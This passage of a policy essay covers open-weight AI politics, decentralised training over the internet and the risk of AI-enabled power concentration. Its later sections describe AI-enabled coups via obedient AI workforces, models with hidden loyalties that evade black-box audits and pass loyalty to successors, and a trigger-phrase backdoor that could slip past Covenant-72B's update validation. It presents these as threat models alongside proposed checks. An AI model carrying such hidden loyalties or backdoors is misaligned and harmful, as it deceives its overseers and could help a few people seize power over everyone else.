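A developer that publishes its weights gives up the bargaining power that Anthropic had over the Pentagon. An army with its own copy doesn't need to negotiate over "all lawful uses", because the developer can't restrict or withdraw the model. Open weights therefore appeal to states as well as to people who distrust states. Goertzel's two futures leave out the combination of open weights and close state ties. That combination already exists in France, and the Pentagon seems to want it in the United States. One of the eight companies the Pentagon approved for classified networks in May was Reflection, an American start-up that intends to publish its weights.

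### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 also started a political argument. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that officials in Washington had raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Options included sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The administration was divided, with its AI adviser David Sacks publicly championing open weights while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

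On 24 July, a week after Kimi K3 appeared, 25 organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that never mentions China. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they think closed models also carry risks, because outsiders can't detect their faults and a few providers become single points of failure. They also say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

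The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Reflection and the military contractor Palantir. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft's later copy of the letter lists about 270. By then Google, OpenAI, Amazon, SpaceX, Scale AI and EdgeRunner had also signed. Many of the companies closest to the American military therefore support open weights, which is hard to reconcile with a contest between state-aligned companies and open AI. But signing doesn't oblige any of them to publish a model, so a company that sells mainly closed models could sign without giving up much.

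Anthropic didn't sign, and on 27 July Dario Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models wouldn't prevent this, since China might train the most dangerous model in secret for its army. It also wouldn't stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

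Amodei instead proposed that the United States stop selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, crack down on smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation. He also proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, ideally worldwide.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a cheaper model to imitate the answers. The letter's signatories call this technique widely used and want the government to deal separately with unlawful copying. Amodei agrees that targeted legal and commercial rules are the right response, but he thinks large distillation operations let China get around chip controls. In his view, they can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.

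It is unclear how much Kimi K3 relies on distillation. thezvi calls it "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why the model is so much weaker at hacking. American models may refuse to answer dangerous questions, which would leave fewer good answers to copy. But Moonshot may also lack suitable training data of its own, which would produce the same pattern. If distillation matters a great deal, the best open models depend on closed ones to keep up with them, and would fall further behind if closed developers stopped the copying.

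Amodei also rejects the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus but a defence could take years. The signatories have a better case in computer security. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of an attack on its systems in July, safeguards in closed models blocked the work, so it used open models that it could run itself. One episode can't settle the question even for computer security, and it can't be applied to biology. The pre-release tests Amodei suggests could at least show which models pose the problem.

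Both sides stood to gain from their positions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers that customers can use to run open models. Palantir builds its products on other companies' models, so cheaper models would probably help it. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, sells access to closed models, and cheap alternatives threaten its profit margins. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal. The measures he does favour would also help Anthropic by slowing its Chinese rivals and making its models harder to imitate. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

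### If a few developers stopped publishing

Developers sometimes change their minds about publishing model weights. Meta was once the best-known publisher of open weights, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba has kept several of its strongest Qwen models closed while publishing the weights of others.

DeepSeek may become more selective about which models it releases openly. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy that sorts its unreleased models into three levels, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). DeepSeek would test each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, without the safeguards that protect its online service. It could publish a model weaker than the best existing open one after routine checks. A model that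 matched the best open one would need a further risk analysis. If a model matched the best models, open or closed, in one of the four areas, DeepSeek would keep the weights private unless it could document a sufficient safety margin. The company also reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, so it may not be final.

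Under these rules, one company's decision whether to publish would affect another's. If Moonshot published a stronger model, more of DeepSeek's models would fall below the best open one and qualify for routine release. If Moonshot stopped publishing, DeepSeek's next model would be more likely to exceed everything already available and so face stricter checks, which means a few withdrawals could lead to more.

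As a compromise, Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The effect is hard to see in the test results, as the new model scored 64% on an index of cybersecurity skills, up from 41% for Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

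The fewer companies there are near the open frontier, the more it would matter if one stopped publishing its weights. In April 2026, three Chinese developers were within 2 points of one another on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), so losing any one of them would hardly have changed what people could download. By late October, the best model with published weights scored 32 on the new version of the index, 26 points behind the leader. On 4 November, the start-up Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 and cut the gap by more than half.

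A shortage of chips could have the same effect as a change of policy. In late November EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing might delay Z.AI's next model until 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Amazon's Ergo makes open models slightly less dependent on China, but Amazon could also stop publishing at any time.

If the makers of Kimi K3.1 Pro and their rivals stopped publishing models, people could still run and adapt Kimi K3.1 Pro for years. But open models would fall about one more month behind closed ones every month, for as long as closed models kept improving. Open access to strong AI currently depends on perhaps half a dozen companies, most of them subject to Chinese law, repeatedly deciding to publish their models. It would be much more secure if independent groups could train comparable models without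 a large data centre.

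## Experiments in training AI on scattered computers

Several groups have trained language models over ordinary internet connections since 2024. The largest has 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is about as good as a model that Meta trained in a data centre three years earlier. The method works, but nobody has yet used it to train anything close to a frontier model.

### Why the chips normally sit together

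The chips in a training run usually share the work by processing different examples. Each chip calculates how the weights should change, and the chips combine their results before starting the next examples so that they all keep training the same model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips exchange these updates several times a second, which is why companies put them in one building and connect them with very fast cables. Internet links are roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower, according to *Decentralized Training Looms* by Pluralis, which develops decentralised training and so has no reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

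For a model with 10 billion parameters, a full set of updates is 20 GB if the update for each parameter takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes. The chips need to send one set at every step, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, or 0.125 GB a second.

Larger models and slower connections make this much worse. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years at that speed.

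### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Most of the later experiments build on DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Participants update their own copies of the model many times before they share anything:

1. Every participant starts with an identical copy of the model and a different portion of the data.
2. Each one trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, such as 100.
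3. Each one compares its new weights with the ones it started from. The difference is its contribution.
4. The participants compress their contributions, share them and take the average.
5. Everyone applies the average to the starting copy, so they all have the same model again, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. Two participants train separately, and one moves it to 0.56 and the other to 0.52. The average change is 0.04, so both begin the next round at 0.54.

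Sharing every 100 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 100, but participants who work alone for longer pull the model in different directions. Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss of quality with as many as 500 steps between exchanges. However, the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI cites later results in which going from one participant to eight was like losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 participants, they would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

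Compression reduces the traffic further. Participants can describe each change less precisely, with 8 bits or even 2, and they can send only the largest changes. In a technique called error feedback, each participant keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to a later contribution, so it eventually sends small changes that add up in the same direction.

The 72-billion-parameter run combined all of these. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing the updates into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sending only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so each block took 896 bits. Sending the full block at 32 bits per number would have taken 131,072 bits, 146 times as many.

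### What the simple sum leaves out

For the 10-billion-parameter model, 8-bit updates halve the file to 10 GB, which takes 80 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. If participants share updates every 100 steps, the sending time averages 0.8 seconds per step instead of 160.

The American company Prime Intellect used almost exactly these settings for INTELLECT-1, a model of the same size. Its participants trained alone for about 38 minutes and then spent about 7 minutes synchronising, according to Epoch AI. That is five times the calculated time, which was for one file crossing one steady connection. Real participants also have to receive other people's updates and wait for the slowest link. Even so, communication took up only about 16% of the time, which is tolerable. A newer version of DiLoCo could avoid much of this delay by sending part of the model while the chips work on another part.

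Uploading the 10 GB file over a 60-megabit-per-second home connection would take 22 minutes. The calculation also leaves out memory, and in DiLoCo every participant needs enough to hold the whole model.

Pluralis avoids the memory problem by splitting the model, so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next. It compresses those results up to 100-fold. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and a slightly smaller one with volunteers. The approach suits large models well because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data that machines pass along but quadruples the calculation each one does, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

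### The main runs

The table compares three models trained over the internet with two trained in ordinary computing clusters. Data is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes (unrelated to crypto tokens). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. All the scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested the models the same way.

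| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Internet, approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | Internet, approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% |
| K2 (LLM360) | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% |
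| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% |

INTELLECT-1 was trained on up to 112 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips at up to 14 sites. It showed that the method worked outside a laboratory, but the model was weak even for its size. Nous Research trained Consilience on Psyche, its decentralised training network. The version in the table dates from when the project was still under way. It scored no better than guessing on MMLU but did better on some easier tests.

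Covenant-72B was the largest training run of its kind when its developers published it in March 2026, and it appears to have remained the largest into December. It slightly beat Llama 2 70B on MMLU with about half the data, but lost to it on five of the other six tests. Lidin and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't controlled. Covenant AI could use better public data than Meta had in 2023, and it finished the model's training on data rich in instructions, code and mathematics. The result is good evidence that scattered training can produce a competent model of this size, but it doesn't rule out that scattering the work made the model worse.

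The run also had problems that a data centre would mostly avoid. Fewer participants joined than expected, so the team had to extend the training schedule. Progress stalled near the end until the team reduced the size of the shared updates.

Prime Intellect has since moved towards reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Scattered machines are well suited to producing the attempts, because each can work alone with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. More than 800 machines helped to train the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 in this way, but the training started from QwQ-32B, a model Alibaba had already trained.

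The company then trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place. By October 2026 it was promoting a coding agent. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes using about 2,000 agents, running on Z.AI's GLM-5.3, to rewrite the coding agent's own software. This is a sign that one of the pioneers finds it easier to build on other developers' models than to train its own over the internet, though companies change products for many reasons.

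### Checking the work of strangers

INTELLECT-1 and Consilience accepted only approved participants. Covenant-72B let anyone join and rewarded contributions through a blockchain called Bittensor, which gave people a reason to cheat. A participant could send random numbers, copy someone else's update or try to sabotage the model.

Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet, in which a validator tests a sample of the updates, because repeating everyone's calculations would double the computation needed for training. The validator measures the model's error on a small amount of text before and after applying one participant's update, and counts the update as useful if the error falls.

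Gauntlet detects copying by assigning each participant specific data to train on. An update trained on that data should improve the model more on that data than on other text. If it improves the model less, the participant probably didn't do the assigned work and gets a negative score. The validator also keeps a running rating of each participant. The system scales every update against the median so that one very large update can't dominate the others.

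These checks seem to have been good enough to produce a working model, but they test only whether an update is useful on average. A patient attacker could do honest work and add a small change that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, which might hardly affect the measured error. A large company faces this risk too, but it knows who its employees are.

Anyone could join the run, but the team expected each participant to have a machine with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Participants exchanged updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. A government could have interrupted the run by ordering Cloudflare to close the accounts, although the group could presumably have moved to another provider.

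### How far this is from frontier training

Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest decentralised runs.

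Anthropic has since given a lower figure for its own models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning. Covenant-72B used about 210 times fewer operations than 10^26. The gap is smaller for the Claude models that used well under 10^26 and could be larger for the strongest. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, thinks that Claude Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10^26 operations.

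Anthropic relied on more than compute, so frontier training is harder to attain than Kaplan's figure makes it look. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), reports McCandlish's view that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms and that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic doesn't publish all those methods, so a volunteer network with 10^26 operations would probably get a worse model than Anthropic did.

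The compute used in decentralised training runs grew about twentyfold a year from 2020 to 2025, against fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculated that decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but it doubts that they will. More recent runs support that doubt. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect had released 16 months earlier. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than frontier training.

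Epoch AI sees the supply of compute, rather than the engineering, as the obstacle. It thinks bandwidth won't be the limit for some time, because developers haven't yet combined all the available techniques. But the largest active network it found, Covenant AI's, would have needed three and a half years to do 10^26 operations. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was almost three times as fast at its peak and would still have needed about 16 months. Its work was also easier to distribute, because volunteers' computers could run separate simulations without constantly exchanging results.

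Money could attract more computers than goodwill does. Epoch AI values the equipment behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI, so the figure shows only how much people will invest in a scattered network when it pays them. Bitcoin pays its miners automatically in a currency they can sell, but a training network can pay people only if someone wants the finished model or the network's own crypto tokens.

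Open development doesn't have to be scattered. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, publishes its code, data and training records as the work proceeds. In August 2026 it started a run of about three months to train a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time, on 18 trillion tokens (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). The run needs about 2.7 × 10^24 operations and uses 792 Nvidia chips, in 11 systems of 72 (虎嗅网 [Huxiu], 2026, *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*). That is more than five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. A group that wants to publish a strong model can probably find one generous cluster owner more easily than thousands of participants.

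Scattered training does not have to be open. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from large companies that spread a run over several of their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could divide a 10-gigawatt run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, so that it would not need that much electricity in one place. Each site would still be large enough for inspectors to find.

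### A quarter of a million graphics cards

Goertzel wants to use the processors that people already own. Nvidia rates its RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, at about 165 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If each card in a scattered network ran at 30% of that rate, or about 50 trillion operations per second, it would do about 3.9 × 10^20 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds).

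| Training run | Operations | RTX 4090s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | about 150 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 1,200 |
| Marin's 535-billion-parameter model | 2.7 × 10^24 | about 7,000 |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | about 260,000 |

Gamers own many more high-end cards than that, so the total isn't absurd. But the estimate assumes that every card runs day and night. If owners lent their cards for eight hours a day, the network would need about 780,000. An RTX 4090 has only 24 GB of memory, and the weights of a 10-billion-parameter model alone take up 20 GB, so the cards would have to train in groups that each hold one copy of the model. With 10,000 groups, the sixfold loss that Epoch AI extrapolated would raise the number of cards needed to more than 1.5 million, all running full time.

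These numbers are rough, and better methods would reduce them. A training run of 10^25 operations needs only about 26,000 cards, or a few thousand data-centre chips. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers start at that level instead of 10^26. One reader of backslashN's post concluded that secret projects would be easier than supporters of a pause had assumed. Vladimir_Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guessed that matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the best new methods.

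### The computers that training figures omit

A developer needs far more computing power than one training run uses. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million on rented H100s, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 40% efficiency.

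Companies use some of their extra compute for research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using a lot of compute on experiments to find out which training methods work before they commit to a long run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. On that model, a group with as much research labour as Anthropic but a hundredth of the research compute would progress at about an eighth of the speed, and would need 43 times as much labour to keep up. The exponents are debatable, but a network with enough compute for one big run is clearly not yet a competitor to a company that can also do hundreds of smaller ones.

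Scattered computers are better suited to research than to one huge training run, because many small experiments can run separately. The hard parts are deciding which experiments are worth doing and whether the results can be trusted.

Serving users also takes a lot of computing power. If a model fits on one machine, a network works well because it can send each request to whichever machine is free. A model that is too big for one machine is much slower over the internet, because each new token has to pass through all the machines that hold parts of the model. Suppose ten home computers share a model and each hop takes 0.03 seconds. One token then takes 0.3 seconds, and an answer that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 50 minutes. The network can answer many people at once, but each of them waits 50 minutes. The owners of the computers might also be able to read what users type.

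Many AI chips are outside the leading laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Even with Google's and Meta's laboratories included, the share was probably under half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. But demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips. Owners who can rent out their machines at a good price have little reason to lend them to a volunteer project.

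### Does Hyperon need a giant data centre?

Everything so far concerns standard neural networks. Goertzel claims that his system, Hyperon, "doesn't need hyperscaler infrastructure", meaning the huge data centres of companies such as Microsoft and Google. He says it can learn on large networks of ordinary computers or on modest networks of ordinary server farms, and that its logical and evolutionary parts need special hardware even less than its neural networks do.

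His reasons are sensible but incomplete. With predictive coding, the machines don't all have to agree on one update, but neighbouring parts of the network still have to communicate. In standard versions, connected layers exchange signals repeatedly before they settle on an answer to a single example. If those layers are in different cities, the delays could be worse than those from DiLoCo's occasional large transfers. Goertzel's team could keep closely connected parts on the same machine, but would then have to show that the loosely connected whole still learns well.

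The internet runs don't provide this evidence. They used backpropagation, the method Goertzel wants to replace, and succeeded by having the computers communicate less often. They partly support his claim about server farms, since Covenant-72B ran on something similar, but not his hopes for phones and laptops. They also slightly weaken the case for Hyperon, because if backpropagation can work over the internet, a decentralised network has less need for a new learning method.

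Goertzel writes about post-LLM AGI on Hyperon as something his team still has to "pull off", and he has conceded that nobody has scaled up predictive coding. His team's OmegaClaw agents rely on large language models for much of their ability, so their successes can't show that Hyperon can do without data centres. His hypothesis is plausible, but the architecture hasn't been tested at anything like the necessary scale. A fair test would involve training Hyperon on scattered machines without help from a large language model, publishing the compute and bandwidth used, and comparing it with a standard model that had the same resources. If Hyperon kept up as both grew tenfold and then a hundredfold, Goertzel would have good evidence for his claim.

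## Concentration of power under each path: models and market data

Scattered computers can't yet train a frontier model, so for some time the strongest AI will probably belong to organisations with very large data centres. Owning such AI brings economic power, but some researchers worry more that a few people could use it to take over a government or stay in office illegally. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) traces this danger to three sources: AI workforces that obey a single leader, models with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. Nobody has yet seized power this way, so the argument rests on how past coups worked and on abilities that AI may soon have.

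### Soldiers and officials who never refuse

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even dictators need supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that those supporters can desert. If AI systems did this work and obeyed only the ruler, the ruler could ignore everyone else.

Recent events in South Korea show how much desertion matters. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got into the building to hold a vote, and within hours they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Obedient drones would probably have kept the members out.

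Close ties between AI companies and the military make this kind of takeover easier, because such systems would reach the armed forces through those ties. A leader who already commands the army is the most obvious person to misuse the systems, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider foreign hackers and people at the companies that build them. They think a frontier company might also build an automated army from scratch, although a functioning government would presumably detect the factories needed to do so.

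The main safeguard would be military AI that refuses clearly illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to do. The hard part is deciding who judges which orders are illegal. A court may take months to rule, but a commander may need an answer in seconds. If the AI defers to the president's lawyers, it does nothing to restrain the president. If it defers to its developer, a private company can overrule an elected government, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. Limiting refusals to a short list of extreme cases, such as orders to arrest legislators or fire on peaceful crowds, would avoid much of this conflict. Armies could also buy AI from several developers and keep human soldiers in the units that guard the capital.

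### Hidden loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty behaves normally most of the time but covertly advances the interests of one person or group. Someone inside the company with control over training could create one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are especially worried about this happening once AI does most of the work of building new AI, because a disloyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits mostly missed a secret loyalty, but checks of the training data found it.

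Military ties make a compromised model more dangerous, because it might end up in weapons and command systems. Secrecy rules also mean that fewer people can look for the problem. But an army can demand training records that no ordinary customer would get, and it has long experience of looking for traitors. That experience is less reassuring if the model is secretly loyal to the head of government, because the investigators report to the same person.

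The useful checks are fairly ordinary. A company can require several people to approve any change to training, keep records that none of them can delete, and let independent auditors see the data as well as the finished model.

### A few people with the best model

The third danger is that a few people inside a company use its next model to gather power for themselves, which requires neither a disloyal model nor an automated army. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to that model and could start using it this way if nobody supervises them. The group could give most of the planning and technical work to copies of the model, so it wouldn't need the many conspirators of a traditional coup, any of whom might talk.

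A secure government project of the kind Aschenbrenner forecast would let fewer outsiders see what insiders were doing, and would leave no rival with a comparable system. Looser ties between the state and companies are less dangerous in this respect, because if the military buys from several competing companies, a plotter at one of them faces others with models almost as good.

A government could prevent exclusive access by giving the legislature, the courts and independent auditors models as capable as those the executive uses. Developers could also limit how much computing power any one employee can direct, and record what employees ask the models to do. These measures have to be in place early, since people with a large enough lead could ignore them.

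MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple model to show how a lead can grow. Suppose two economies follow the same path, but A is one period ahead of B. If each has size e^t at time t, which is ordinary exponential growth, A is always e times as large as B, or about 2.7 times. If growth itself speeds up, so that each has size e^(t²), the ratio becomes:

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

A is 2.7 times as large as B at the start, about 20 times after one period and about 150 times after two. The gap grows only because A started earlier. The model assumes that B can't copy A's methods or buy its products, but in practice laggards usually can. Publishing strong AI models is one way to make sure they can, although a leader that saw the danger to its lead might stop publishing.

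### Who owns the computers

All three dangers grow when fewer organisations have the computing power to run large numbers of AI systems. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips, measuring each type as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. This conversion uses the chips' maximum speeds, so it is only a rough guide to useful work, and the data don't cover every owner. *AI Chip Owners* explains that Epoch AI counts rented chips under their owners, and that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

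The market research firm Synergy is the usual source of figures for cloud services in general, including those unrelated to AI. Its latest figures are in Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q3*, and those for the previous year are in Synergy Research Group (2025), *Cloud Market Share Trends*.

| What the share measures | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% (63% in early 2024) |
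| Use of AI compute, end of 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | 15–20% |
| Cloud spending, July–September 2026 | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 61% (63% a year earlier) |

Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose users include outside customers, so a large owner of compute isn't necessarily using it to build frontier models.

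AI compute is also highly concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, not counting smuggled chips. The two Chinese figures differ partly because one measures where the chips are and the other who owns them. Location may matter more for the state-aligned path, because American officials can get a court order to enter the buildings that hold most of the world's AI compute.

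Epoch AI estimates that AI companies and their suppliers are spending close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres in 2026, and this takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings has reached 2.5% of GDP, about double its average from 2009 to 2024. The companies with the most to invest are already very large. Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla were together worth $22 trillion, or 19% of the world's stock market value, according to *Market Actors*, an undated analysis on a site hosted by Hugging Face.

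OpenAI and Anthropic may soon use a much larger share of the world's AI chips. By You's figures, Anthropic now spends more on compute and infrastructure in a week than the $433 million it spent in all of 2023. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, which would give them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

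The analyst Dylan Patel expects this to happen sooner. He forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Both calculations extrapolate from a period of extraordinary growth, which Epoch AI doubts can continue for long unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

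### Is this a monopoly or a fierce competition?

In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". It argues that the start-ups that seemed likely to disrupt the industry now depend on it, with Microsoft backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backing Anthropic. Cloud companies earn money whichever start-up wins, and they benefit from the data-centre boom even if AI falls short of expectations.

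The ownership figures support this argument, but another part of the report is now out of date. AI Now wrote that AI lacked a consistent revenue stream and had no profitable uses in sight. Anthropic has since taken in $16.8 billion in revenue in a single quarter of 2026. This is not profit, but it makes Anthropic less dependent on its backers than it was in 2025.

Dirk Auer and Geoffrey Manne of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that accepts corporate funding, take nearly the opposite view. In *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024), they point out that OpenAI overtook Google and Meta even though both had far more data about their users. They argue that if size were decisive, one of those companies would have created ChatGPT.

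The cloud market also offers some support for them. Amazon's share fell from 29% to 26% in a year, while Google's rose from 13% to 16%. SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time, with 3% and 2%. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that the newcomers were disrupting the market, but he expects many of them to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share and adds the squares. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and one with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. American authorities have treated a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The nine cloud companies that Haranas lists with shares of 2% or more give a score of about 1,350 for 2026, and smaller companies would add very little. The three largest contributed 1,410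 points in 2025 and 1,293 in 2026. By this measure the cloud market is fairly concentrated, but slightly less so than in 2025.

Auer and Manne therefore have a reasonable case about the market for cloud services and AI models, where customers can choose among several suppliers. AI Now's case is stronger for the underlying hardware, where the five largest owners increased their share by eight percentage points in less than two years. But neither side's evidence is of much use in judging the risk of a coup, because five companies can compete fiercely for customers and still obey the same president. Competition protects people against a plotter inside one company far better than against a government with authority over all five.

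### Voting with tokens

An open network with no single owner could still end up controlled by a few people. Many blockchain projects let holders of their crypto tokens vote on rule changes, with one vote per token. In other systems, holders commit tokens as a deposit, or "stake", and their influence depends on its size.

Suppose the four largest holders in a network have 20%, 15%, 10% and 8% of the tokens, and thousands of people share the rest. The first three have 45%, which isn't enough. All four have 53%, so they can outvote everyone else. The smallest number of parties that can do this is called the Nakamoto coefficient, after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, and here it is four. (Some systems require two-thirds or another threshold instead of half.)

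By the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the same network would look unconcentrated. The four large holders contribute 400 + 225 + 100 + 64 = 789 points, and the thousands of small ones add almost nothing, so the total is far below 1,800. The index was designed for markets, where a company with 20% of sales can't control its competitors' customers, so it doesn't reflect the fact that a bare majority in a vote decides for everyone.

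Low turnout concentrates power further. If the small holders who vote have only 15% of all tokens between them, the votes cast add up to 68% of all tokens, and the two largest holders' 35% becomes a majority of the votes cast.

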